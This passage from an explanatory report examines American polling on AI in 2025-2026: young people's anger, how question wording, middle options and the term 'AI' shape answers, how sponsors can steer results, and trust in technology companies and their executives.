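However, people don't always become more concerned about AI when they expect it to eliminate jobs. Among adults aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72% over those two years, while the share who felt more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%. Many people in this group are close to retirement and may expect other people to lose their jobs. Dreksler and colleagues found in earlier surveys that people generally thought AI was more likely to raise unemployment than to lower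 it, but most in North America and Europe did not expect to be replaced themselves in the next few years.

#### Are young people the most negative?

Polls differ on whether young adults are more negative about AI than older adults. In the ABC survey, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Pew found that adults under 30 and those over 65 had similar levels of concern. In Navigator's poll, younger people liked AI more: 47% of those under 55 had a favourable view, compared with 36% of those aged 55 and over. Navigator's younger group includes everyone from students to people in their fifties, so those in their twenties could easily have a less favourable view than the group as a whole.

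Grouping people by age also hides a difference between men and women. Among people under 55, 58% of men and 36% of women viewed AI favourably. That 22-point gap is twice as large as the gap between Navigator's two age groups, so a headline about what "young people" think of AI may leave out the larger difference.

### Anger among young Americans

Dreksler and colleagues found few survey questions about feelings. They also criticised the shortage of good surveys that track opinion over time and of questions tested to check that they measure what they are meant to. A pollster who wanted to know in 2026 whether Americans were becoming angrier about AI therefore had few earlier results for comparison.

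A survey by Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures asked Americans aged 14 to 29 about their feelings toward AI in 2025 and again in 2026. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) describes the second round, a web survey of 1,572 people from a probability-based panel in February and March. In that round, 31% felt angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Excitement fell from 36% to 22% and hope from 27% to 18%, while anxiety was steady at 42%. Curiosity, which Gallup first asked about in 2026, was the most common feeling, at 49%.

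Gallup asked respondents how far they agreed that they felt each emotion, not how strongly they felt it, and counted everyone who answered "agree" or "strongly agree". The 31% counted as angry could therefore include both a student who is furious and one who is mildly annoyed. Separate figures for "strongly agree" would help only a little, because that answer shows how sure people are that they feel angry, and someone can be quite sure of being only slightly angry.

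Respondents could also report more than one emotion. The five percentages add up to 162, so many people must have done so, and some who were angry may also have been curious. *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026) quotes the full report's description of a generation "neither wholly rejecting AI nor fully embracing it".

Anger was most common among people who never used AI, 59% of whom were angry, compared with 18% of daily users. But only 19% of the sample never used AI, so they made up a little over a third of the angry respondents. The other angry respondents used it at least every few months. Anger among daily users was about the same as the year before, which suggests that most of the increase came from people who used AI less often or not at all.

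It isn't clear whether people avoid AI because they are angry or feel angry because they know little about it, and both could be true. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that moral objections predicted lower use of AI months later, which gives some support to the first explanation.

Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested to Axios that AI may be making young people angry by reducing their chances of entry-level work. Consistent with this, the share of employed young people who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. But eight in ten young people also thought that using AI tools would probably make it harder for them to learn in the future, so some of the anger, particularly among school students, may have little to do with entry-level jobs.

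Of all the results discussed so far, this one comes closest to measuring hostility. It still leaves several questions open:

- **Whom are they angry at?** A respondent might blame OpenAI, an employer, a teacher who requires AI, classmates who cheat with it or the technology itself.
- **What do they want?** Agreement that AI makes someone angry does not show whether that person wants AI companies to change or to disappear.
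- **Does it last?** Two surveys a year apart show that more people felt angry in 2026. They do not show how long any one person stayed angry.
- **Are older people less angry?** The survey included nobody over 29, so it can't show whether young Americans are angrier about AI than their parents.

### How much the issue matters to voters

Pollsters can gauge how much an issue matters to people by asking them to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership in September 2026, 13% named inflation or the cost of living, and 10% named immigration. Only 1% gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. That share had not risen above 1% since March.

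More people pick AI when pollsters offer it as an answer. In December 2025, 7% of Navigator's respondents picked it as a priority for the president and Congress. By September 2026 the share had more than doubled to 16%, but far more people picked living costs and inflation (60%), the economy and jobs (44%) or health care (38%). Respondents could evidently choose more than one issue, so picking AI did not mean they considered it the most important.

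Some news reports make AI sound like a bigger concern for voters than the polls suggest. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in research by the polling firm Blue Rose. This is compatible with Gallup's result because few people name those three issues either, so AI could outrank them all and still be far down the list. In Gallup's September survey, abortion and the environment each got 1%, the same as technology, and guns got less than half a percent. When NBC asked voters in March to choose the most important issue, 2% chose climate change and 2% chose abortion.

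According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in the November 2026 congressional elections, but not their most important issue. NBC's exit polls, which Knox reported, found that voters were most concerned with economic issues. These results are compatible because a voter can consider an issue major without ranking it first.

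A question about priorities may also separate issues that voters see as connected. A voter might decide how to vote because of a data center planned near her town. Asked to name the country's biggest problem, she could well say "the cost of living", because she worries that the data center will affect her electricity bill. The poll would count her answer under inflation and would not record her opinion of data centers.

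Voters who cared about AI often had no obvious party to support. In the survey that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Election results are therefore a poor measure of how strongly Americans feel about AI, even though the issue clearly mattered more to them in late 2026 than a year earlier.

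### Views in other countries

People in China and India have more positive opinions of AI than Americans do, so Americans' views are not typical of the world. Dreksler and colleagues say that poorer countries are badly underrepresented in the research.

The surveys in the database end in 2023, before most of the recent increase in concern among young Americans. The differences between countries may have grown since then, or shrunk if young people elsewhere have also become more concerned.

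International comparisons also have problems that a national poll avoids. Words such as "concerned" and "angry" may be stronger or milder in translation, and people in some countries are more likely than people elsewhere to agree with any statement a pollster reads out. In countries where many people have no internet access, online surveys can miss much of the population, and the people they do reach may be richer and more enthusiastic about technology. This could explain some of the optimism that surveys find in India.

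Opinion can also vary as much within a country as between countries. In the United States, most men under 55 like AI, while most women of the same age do not.

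## How question wording changes the answers

In March 2026, 55% of Americans told one national pollster that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In May, 39% told another that AI does more harm than good. Opinion is unlikely to have improved that much in two months, especially since Navigator's polls showed it worsening over the year. The two pollsters asked different questions and offered different answer choices, which probably explains much of the gap.

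### A question with a middle option and one without

The higher figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lower one comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on an annual survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University. Gallup's question appears below as Gallup (2025) printed it with the previous year's results. The answers are in percentages:

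| | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Gallup, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the question | "When it comes to your day-to-day life, do you think AI will…" | "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…" |
| More harm than good | 55 | 39 |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | Not offered | 52 |
| More good than harm | 34 | 9 |
| No opinion | 11 | – |

A journalist could accurately report that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good by citing Quinnipiac's poll, or that most don't by citing Gallup's.

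A larger share of Quinnipiac's respondents expected harm, but Gallup's result is more negative by net score (−30, compared with −21 for Quinnipiac). In Gallup's poll, respondents who saw more harm outnumbered those who saw more good by more than four to one, while in Quinnipiac's the ratio was about 1.6 to one.

The gap between the polls is larger for "more good" than for "more harm". If Gallup had dropped the middle option and got exactly Quinnipiac's percentages, 16 points of the 52% in the middle would have moved to "more harm", 25 to "more good" and 11 to no opinion. That would suggest many people in Gallup's middle group lean toward a positive view of AI, but not strongly enough to say so when they can choose a middle option. The ABC News poll fits this, since nearly everyone in it took a side and 42% called AI good for society.

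Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of the classic experiments on middle options in the 1970s, giving different versions of a question to random parts of the same sample. They found that many more people take a middle position when the question offers one, but the balance between the two sides usually changes little. That balance differs greatly between the two AI polls, so either people with mixed feelings about AI lean to one side more than is usual, or the polls differ in more than the middle option.

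The two polls also differ in several other ways. Quinnipiac asked what AI will do to a person's daily life, while Gallup asked what AI does, without saying to whom. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults, while Gallup's series uses a web panel, with a May sample of 3,270 (Gallup, 2026). People may answer a live interviewer differently than they answer a web survey.

Answers can also vary widely with the subject of the question. Quinnipiac asked the same people about daily life, education and health care, each time with no middle option. For education, 64% expected more harm than good, compared with 55% for daily life and 45% for health care. That 19-point range is wider than the 16-point gap between Quinnipiac and Gallup, so comparing the two pollsters suggests that a middle option matters but can't show how much. A controlled test would randomly split one sample and offer a middle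 option to only one half, with both halves interviewed on the same dates.

Comparing each pollster's results over time is safer. Over about a year, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% in Quinnipiac's polls and from 31% to 39% in Gallup's. Each pollster kept its wording, so wording can't explain either increase. Gallup's 2026 figure is less dramatic than the one-year rise suggests, because 40% had seen more harm than good in 2023.

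#### What the middle answer means

The share of people who choose a middle option varies by subject. In the 2025 survey, Gallup also asked whether increased tariffs do more harm or more good to the US economy. Only 16% said they did an equal mix of both, compared with 57% who gave the equivalent answer about AI. So the size of the middle group on AI reflects people's opinions as well as the design of the question.

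In 2024, Gallup described the belief that AI does equal amounts of harm and good as "net neutral". But like Pew's middle option, that answer could attract people who feel strongly about both the harm and the good, as well as people who hardly think about AI. Ruth, the Ohio bookkeeper, might choose it because her chatbot is useful and the data center is a nuisance.

Pollsters don't always give much prominence to people who choose a neutral answer. One heading in Gallup's 2025 report was "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good", although only 31% of respondents had said so. Gallup explained in the paragraph below that this was the balance among people who were not neutral.

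### Agreeing with statements and admitting ignorance

Many pollsters read out a statement and ask whether people agree. Some respondents agree with almost anything, perhaps out of politeness or because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Schuman and Presser showed this by reading opposite statements about crime to two random groups. One statement was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions, and the other was the reverse. A majority of each group agreed with the statement they heard.

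A survey statement can be so mild that hardly anyone would reject it. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans whether AI and robots are technologies that require careful management. According to Appendix C of their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. People who love AI and people who fear it could both agree, so the result is poor evidence of what either group wants.

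Polls can also exaggerate opinion by leaving out a "don't know" option. Quinnipiac's question about daily life did not offer one, and only 11% failed to choose a side. Later in the interview, Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. That question included the option "or don't you know enough about it to say", and 46% chose it, almost as many as the 47% who said their interests were not represented.

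The contrast is sharpest among respondents who told Quinnipiac they knew hardly anything about AI. On the question about daily life, 83% of them took a side, and 61% expected more harm than good. On the question about their interests, 69% said they didn't know enough. The two questions cover different subjects, and a person can have a reasonable hunch about AI's effects without knowing who runs the companies. Still, a poll that doesn't offer "don't know" will probably count some opinions that people formed only when asked.

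### Calling it AI, an algorithm or a computer program

The name of a technology can affect what people think of it. Researchers have described very similar systems to the public as algorithms, robots, computer programs and artificial intelligence. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether the choice of term matters in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022).

In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and answered questions about it. The term accounted for 44% of the variation between participants' answers on how familiar the thing seemed, 36% on tangibility (whether they could picture it), and between 11% and 18% on qualities such as complexity and competence. Participants thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more complex than a "computer" and more human than most of the alternatives.

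The same participants then judged whether the technology could do 13 tasks better than a person, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Their judgements did not differ significantly between "artificial intelligence" and any other term. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a machine with a human, they may think of it only as "not a human", whatever it is called.

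The second experiment is closer to an opinion poll. Langer and colleagues asked 622 people to read a short story in which a system either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated an employee's telephone calls. They changed only the name of the system, except in some versions where a human manager made the decision instead. Participants considered an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer than "artificial intelligence", and they trusted those two and a "robot" more than AI. But when they rated the procedure on seven detailed questions about justice, the name made no significant difference.

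No term did best in every setting. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating calls and the worst for assigning maintenance work. Each of the 14 versions of the story had about 44 readers on average, so estimates for any one version are rough.

Langer and colleagues repeated a study by Min Kyung Lee that had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager when the task was assigning work. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four terms, people trusted it less than the manager. They conclude that a researcher's choice of term can determine whether a study confirms earlier work. That is plausible, but one of the four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so chance or some other difference between the studies must also have affected the results.

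Names may affect feelings as well. For *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020), researchers collected words connected with AI from 705 people, then studied how those terms affected the anxiety of another 552. They found that wording had an effect, and people viewed "computers" more favourably than robots or "new technologies". When a poll lists AI without explaining it, some respondents may be picturing a humanoid robot and others a spreadsheet, which could affect their answers.

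Zhang and Dafoe found a much smaller effect when they randomly varied the wording of their statement about careful management. Some of their 2,000 respondents read about "AI", some about "robots" and some about "AI and robots". Average agreement differed by less than a tenth of a point on a scale from "totally disagree" to "totally agree", a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, most people agreed whichever version they read, which limited how much the name could change the average.

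In another part of their survey, Zhang and Dafoe showed people ten applications, such as Google Search and driverless cars, and asked which used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Each person saw only one of the four terms. This time the term did affect the answers, for nine of the ten applications. People who saw "automation" ticked about one more application on average than people who saw "artificial intelligence". So a pollster who swaps one term for another may change what respondents think the question is about, even if their opinion of each application stays the same.

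#### Adding AI to a question about something else

Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, compared two wordings of a question about trust. Some people rated how much they trusted those in charge of American companies to do what is best for society, while others rated those in charge of companies "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The researchers used similar pairs of questions for police precincts, hospitals and government agencies, and collected 18,758 answers in all.

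Mentioning AI lowered trust in the police from 4.53 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale, and trust in companies by 0.42 points. Trust in hospitals fell less. Trust in government agencies rose slightly, which Collins and Jones found puzzling, though they suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. They also tried other phrases, to check that people weren't just reacting to a longer question or to any novelty. Mentioning mindfulness training lowered trust in the police by only 0.03 points. In most cases "machine learning" lowered trust less than "artificial intelligence" did, although machine learning is the method behind most modern AI.

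These are among the largest effects in this research from changing a few words, but they don't come from wording alone. A police force that uses AI differs from one that doesn't, and people may have good reasons to trust it less. The comparison with machine learning is better evidence that the name itself matters, because both phrases could describe the same software.

All of these data predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Langer's participants were also mostly British, and the study's strongest finding was about familiarity, the quality that has probably changed the most since then. The term "artificial intelligence" may have sounded remote in 2021 to someone who now asks a chatbot for recipes. It could also have gained new associations, such as layoffs, cheating and data centers. The older experiments show that names can matter, but their numbers are a poor guide to how much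 the term "AI" changes answers in 2026.

### What people read before they answer

Newer experiments have tested longer texts. Critics of the technology industry often argue that journalists mislead the public by writing about AI as if it were a person that thinks, decides and hallucinates. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested that argument between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

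Hou and colleagues had most of their 815 American participants read seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles, either about chatbots' underlying models or about the systems that recommend products and videos. They wrote two versions of each set. In one, they said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other they referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics including who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers and whether it is good for society.

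The human-like language made little or no difference. For each of 13 outcomes, Hou and colleagues compared how well the data fitted an effect of the language and no effect. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. But in a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording in a news-style article increased trust in AI, so the question remains unsettled. A single reading session also can't show what years of human-like descriptions might do.

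Another 97 participants read articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, but this result is less reliable because the questions about testing differed before and after. Their views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed. Participants reacted far more to what the articles said about AI than to whether the wording made it sound human.

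A much shorter text can also affect answers. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, read about its environmental harms, or read nothing. Participants then rated AI's impact on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

People who had read nothing averaged 8.5, which is slightly positive. The text about benefits raised the average by 20.5 points, and the text about costs lowered it by 29.4, making it clearly negative. Whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

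The effects on general opinions of AI were much weaker. Reading about environmental harms lowered ratings of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points, about a third of the drop on the environmental question. Ratings of AI's impact on people's own lives and on their work each fell by less than 6 points, and both results depended on statistical adjustments. The positive text did not significantly change any of these three ratings, possibly because it was mainly about energy-saving technology in buildings, while the negative text was about AI more generally.

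Brodeur and colleagues also asked people how well informed they felt about AI and the environment. Those who had read any of the texts rated themselves 4 to 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who had read nothing. Reading a few facts seems to have made people realize how little they knew, which may be why the same facts could change their opinion of AI's environmental impact so easily.

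Reading about AI's benefits or risks can change people's general opinion of it. In an American experiment in May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 people a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Another 1,330 read only a short definition. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 to 7. The benefits article raised the average rating by 0.4 points, and the risks article lowered it by 0.8. The risks article also increased support for federal regulation, but the benefits article did not reduce it.

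The length of a message may matter too. In an earlier experiment that gave people one sentence for or against AI, 59% supported its development after the favourable sentence, 55% after the unfavourable one and 58% with neither. A single slanted sentence before a poll question may therefore skew the result only slightly, while a series of worries could skew it much more.

In both of the larger experiments, the negative text changed answers to the main question more than the positive text did. But all of these researchers measured opinions soon after people had read something, usually without an opposing argument. Outside an experiment, people forget articles, skip them and read replies to them. A poll taken straight after an argument therefore measures opinions while the argument is fresh in people's minds, and those opinions may be different a week later.

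### How a sponsor can steer a result

Companies and campaign groups pay for many polls, and they usually hope for a particular answer. They can get it by slanting the questions, without inventing any figures, and the margin of error doesn't measure the effect of the slant. Pollsters sometimes acknowledge the effect of wording in their technical notes. Fox News (2026) warned beneath the results of an April poll that "question wording and order can influence results", and Bentley University has published a similar warning about its surveys with Gallup.

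Question order affects answers by bringing some considerations to mind before others. Quinnipiac's poll, which had no sponsor with a stake in AI, shows how this could happen. Before asking whether AI would do more harm than good, interviewers asked how excited people were about AI, how concerned they were, whether it was developing faster than they expected and how much they trusted the information it produces. Someone who has just said she is very concerned may want her next answers to be consistent with that.

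Nobody can tell from the published figures whether this raised the 55%, because everyone heard the questions in the same order. Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking the general question first, or by randomizing the order, as NBC News did with its list of names.

A preamble that seems only to explain a term can have a similar effect. Quinnipiac introduced AI as technology that lets computers do "tasks that humans typically do", which is accurate but could remind people of their jobs. Gallup's tariff question began by saying that tariffs are a type of tax on imports. That is also accurate, and some respondents would have needed the explanation, but few people like the word "tax". A sponsor could truthfully define AI by its use of electricity to encourage a hostile answer, or by its use in detecting cancer to encourage a friendly one.

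#### One sponsored poll, several possible headlines

Sponsors can also put an argument into the question. *Flash Survey* (2026), by the polling firm Morning Consult, questioned 1,976 adults on February 25, 2026, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. The US Department of War was then in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Anthropic's AI.

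Two-thirds of respondents (67%) said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. That question did not mention any risk to the country. When another question set the companies' right to restrict their technology against the military's need for full access to protect national security, 53% sided with the companies and 29% with the military.

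The argument may not account for all of the 14-point difference, because one question asked about a responsibility to set limits and the other about being allowed to impose them. Still, a sponsor could publish the 67% to show overwhelming support for the companies or the 53% to show a divided public.

In the same poll, 71% agreed with a statement that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons "even if we choose not to deploy them". The statement included reasons for doing so, namely understanding the technology and defending the country against enemies who might use it. When people instead chose between policies, 21% wanted to develop and deploy such weapons, 49% wanted research without deployment, and 13% opposed even research.

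An arms manufacturer could announce that seven in ten Americans support developing AI weapons, while a group campaigning for a ban could use answers from the same people on the same day to announce that only one in five wants them on the battlefield.

The reasons built into the statement seem to have made little difference to the 71%, since about as many people (21% plus 49%, or 70%) supported research when the other question gave no argument for it. Readers are more likely to be misled if they see one answer quoted without the other. Morning Consult reported both in its memo, and also said that 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute with Anthropic. But it opened the memo by accusing the Department of War of making "threats and ultimatums", so a reader should still look at the questions before accepting the summary.

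### One question in three forms

Suppose a pollster wants to know whether Americans think AI does more harm than good. Here is one way to ask:

"AI data centers are driving up families' electricity bills. Do you agree or disagree that AI does more harm than good?"

Ruth has been worrying about her bill, so she agrees. This version gives an argument for one side, then asks people to accept or reject a statement from the same side. The result could show how many people agree that AI is harmful after hearing a complaint about electricity. That might help a campaign group test a slogan, but it would not be a fair estimate of what the public thinks. If the pollster published the figure without the opening sentence, readers could not tell that people had heard the complaint before answering.

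The pollster could drop the complaint and give both sides:

"Do you think AI does more harm than good to American society, or more good than harm?"

Ruth hesitates and says "more harm". This version is balanced and specifies what AI might harm. It would show which way people lean when they have to pick a side, which helps predict a yes-or-no vote. But it can't distinguish Ruth from someone who thinks AI is a catastrophe, and it pushes people with no opinion to give one.

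A longer version avoids both problems:

"Do you think AI does more harm than good to American society, more good than harm, or about equal amounts of each, or haven't you thought about it enough to say?"

The pollster then asks anyone who picks harm or good, "Is that a lot more or a little more?", and reverses the order of harm and good for half the sample. Ruth now answers "about equal amounts", because her chatbot saves her an hour a day. A pollster could use this version to estimate how many people have taken a side and how many think the imbalance is large. It would give a lower figure for harm than the forced choice, and a sponsor could use it to make a controversy look smaller than it is. The fairest report would give all the answers, including the share of people who hadn't thought about it.

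Ruth's opinion of AI was the same each time, but the first two versions of the question put her among the people who see more harm, and the third put her in the middle. None of the three versions would show whether she hates AI.

A pollster who could afford 3,000 interviews would do best to assign 1,000 people at random to each of the three versions. The groups would then differ only by chance and in the wording they heard, so a gap of more than about 4 points between any two would probably be due to the wording.

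## Views of technology companies and their leaders

In August 2025, 59% of Americans had a positive view of the computer industry, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. Of the 25 sectors, only farming did better. Yet in June 2026, only 20% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in large technology companies, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026). The ten months between the polls explain little of the gap, because confidence in these companies has not been above 32% since Gallup first asked about them in 2020. The polls measured different things, and people can like an industry without having much confidence in its biggest companies.

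### Gallup's ratings of industries

Gallup has asked Americans every August since 2001 to rate a list of industries from "very positive" to "very negative", with "neutral" in the middle. In 2011, 72% rated the computer industry positively, which Gallup described as the highest rating any industry had received. In 2012, 73% rated it positively and 10% negatively.

Ratings of the computer and internet industries jumped in 2017. In 2018, around the time of the techlash, they fell by more than they had risen, leaving the internet industry with its lowest rating since 2004. Gallup suggested that bad publicity about users' privacy and online news may have contributed to the fall. According to The Washington Times (2022), these two industries lost more support between 2017 and 2022 than any others on the list, much of it before the pandemic.

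The table compares 2018 with three later years, for which the figures come from Gallup (2021), Gallup (2022) and Gallup (2024):

| | Computer: positive (%) | Computer: negative (%) | Internet: positive (%) | Internet: negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 45 | 27 |
| 2021 | 51 | 17 | 35 | 40 |
| 2022 | 50 | 15 | 36 | 38 |
| 2024 | 52 | 16 | 36 | 40 |

The computer and internet industries both had record low ratings in 2021, and the computer industry fell another point in 2022. But most people who stopped rating the computer industry positively did not start rating it negatively. Between 2012 and 2022, its positive ratings fell by 23 points and its negative ratings rose by only 5, while the share of neutral answers grew to 34%. Even in 2022, it had the third-best net score on the list. The internet industry, however, gained more critics, who have outnumbered its supporters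 in every year shown since 2021.

The names of the two industries may explain part of the difference in their ratings. Swift noted in *Americans Rate Computer Industry Better Than Internet* that Gallup did not define "computer industry" and that people could have been thinking of hardware makers. Ruth, the Ohio bookkeeper, might think of her laptop when asked about the computer industry and of Facebook when asked about the internet industry, and neither answer would show what she thinks of OpenAI.

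The computer industry's recovery to 59% in 2025 is weak evidence that opinion improved, because Gallup usually asks only about 500 people about each industry and did not list the 7-point rise since 2024 among that year's significant changes. The next change was a significant drop. Gallup titled its September 2026 announcement, which Targeted News Service republished, "Computer Sector Leads Drops in Industry Ratings." In 2021, Gallup treated only changes of more than seven points as meaningful. If it used the same standard in 2026, the computer industry's rating was probably about 51% or lower, close to its record low. The 2025 figure may also have been too high by chance, which would exaggerate the drop.

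#### Party and the industry's reputation

Republicans accounted for the computer industry's low rating in 2021. According to Gallup's *Image Ratings of Several U.S. Industries Tumble* (2021), the share of Republicans with a positive view of the industry fell from 54% to 38% in a year, while the share among Democrats rose from 56% to 65%. People tend to rate industries more favorably when their own party holds the presidency, and Republicans had just lost it. Gallup suggested that some Republicans may also have disliked companies' public stands on racial justice and voting rights.

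The Harris Poll (2026) found that technology companies had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, a reversal that began in 2024. It attributed this partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and partly to the Trump administration's support for AI. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said in Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) that every AI company in its survey except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

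These swings are a reason to doubt that most critics of the industry hate it, since hatred usually lasts. If many people's opinions of technology companies depend on who is president, or on which side the companies seem to have taken, those opinions could improve again. The averages can't rule out a smaller group in either party that has hated the industry throughout.

### Confidence in companies and their leaders

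Gallup's question about confidence gives stronger evidence that public opinion has recently turned against large technology companies. The share of Americans with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% in 2025 to 41% in 2026, and no other institution on Gallup's list had a similar rise. Another 38% had "some" confidence.

Even so, Americans had no more confidence in several other powerful institutions than in technology companies. In Gallup (2026), 17% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, 14% in television news and 9% in Congress. More people also had very little or no confidence in each of these than in technology companies. Small business was far ahead at 67%, so Americans don't seem to distrust companies simply for trying to make money.

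*Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) announced the results of a Pew survey from November 2026. A local news site in New York gave the full answers in *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). Pew asked 1,754 adults how confident they were that the leaders of technology companies would do what is best for the public. A great deal of confidence was the answer of 4%, while 29% had a fair amount, 45% had little and 22% had none. The combined 33% with at least a fair amount of confidence was about the same as for elected officials (32%) and lower than for business leaders (38%), journalists (52%) and the military (75%).

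Pew's question probably produces higher figures than Gallup's in general, so Pew's 33% for technology executives and Gallup's 20% for technology companies do not show that Americans trust the executives more. People will more readily claim "a fair amount" of confidence, Pew's wording, than "quite a lot", Gallup's. Journalists scored 52% in Pew's survey, while newspapers scored only 17% in Gallup's.

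Pew's question also sets a high standard. A respondent could say that executives won't put the public first because their job is to serve shareholders. That answer would describe how companies work, and many shareholders would agree with it.

Questions about power get some of the most negative answers. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* (St. Aubin, 2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans thought social media companies had too much influence on politics, and 55% thought the same of news outlets. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country than big government. This comparison doesn't show how threatened anyone felt. In the same poll, 79% were confident that they controlled technology rather than the reverse.

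### Famous companies and obscure ones

Opinions of individual companies differ much more than the industry averages suggest. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) includes a December 2025 survey of 4,655 people from online panels. The firm prepared the research for America Is All In, a coalition that promotes action on climate change, and the advocacy group Climate Power published it. Much of it tests messages for candidates for governor, but the question about companies was neutral. Respondents could say they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of each company, or that they hadn't heard enough.

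All figures in the table are percentages except the net scores. The last column excludes people who had not heard enough to give an opinion. It shows the difference between the favourable and unfavourable shares, divided by their sum.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Haven't heard enough | Net favourability | Net among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78 | 19 | 3 | +58 | +61 |
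| Amazon | 76 | 21 | 3 | +56 | +57 |
| Facebook | 62 | 35 | 3 | +27 | +28 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 13 | 79 | −5 | −24 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 36 | 35 | −7 | −11 |
| X (Twitter) | 32 | 48 | 19 | −16 | −20 |
| xAI | 11 | 33 | 56 | −22 | −50 |

People who haven't heard of a company count as neither favourable nor unfavourable, so they pull its net favourability toward zero. For a company as little known as Anthropic, the net score mostly reflects how few people know it. Among respondents with an opinion of Anthropic, unfavourable views outnumbered favourable ones by about five to three, but its net score was only −5 because 79% had no opinion. OpenAI had a slightly worse net score than Anthropic, but a better one among people who had an opinion.

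The last column also can't be used to predict what everyone else will think once they hear of Anthropic, because people who already know an AI company differ from those who don't. Alvarez and colleagues found that men were about 12 points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic, and men under 55 have a much better opinion of AI than women of the same age. Opinions of the company may also have changed since December 2025. The Harris Poll ranked it far above OpenAI in May 2026, when Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War had recently been in the news.

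Blue Rose Research concluded that Americans "aren't anti-Tech" but have concerns about AI companies specifically. The first claim is well supported. Only 19% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of Google, including those who dislike it slightly. The second claim is harder to establish because Google is also one of the largest AI developers. People may rate it on the search engine and maps they have used for years, so the survey could be comparing companies with familiar products to companies without them.

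People can also like a product and dislike the person who owns it. Pew found that two-thirds of Americans had an unfavourable view of Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, Meta (Sakla, 2025, *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg*). Ten months later, 62% of Blue Rose's respondents had a favourable view of Facebook. If both results held for the same population, more than a quarter of Americans liked Facebook and disliked Zuckerberg.

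People can like a technology company without trusting the industry with AI. In Blue Rose's research, 78% liked Google, but only 27% trusted technology companies "a lot or some" to develop AI to do the right thing. If the firm's different samples are comparable, at least half the public liked Google without expressing that trust. When Blue Rose asked whom people trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centers, 26% picked "Big Tech companies" and 49% picked oil and gas companies.

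### Trust in named executives

The most negative figures about technology leaders come from a poll of just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, which CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published in August 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" The share who answered "don't trust" was 81% for Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, 79% for its chairman, Peter Thiel, 71% for Zuckerberg, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman. Of the nine leaders, Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, but only 35% trusted him.

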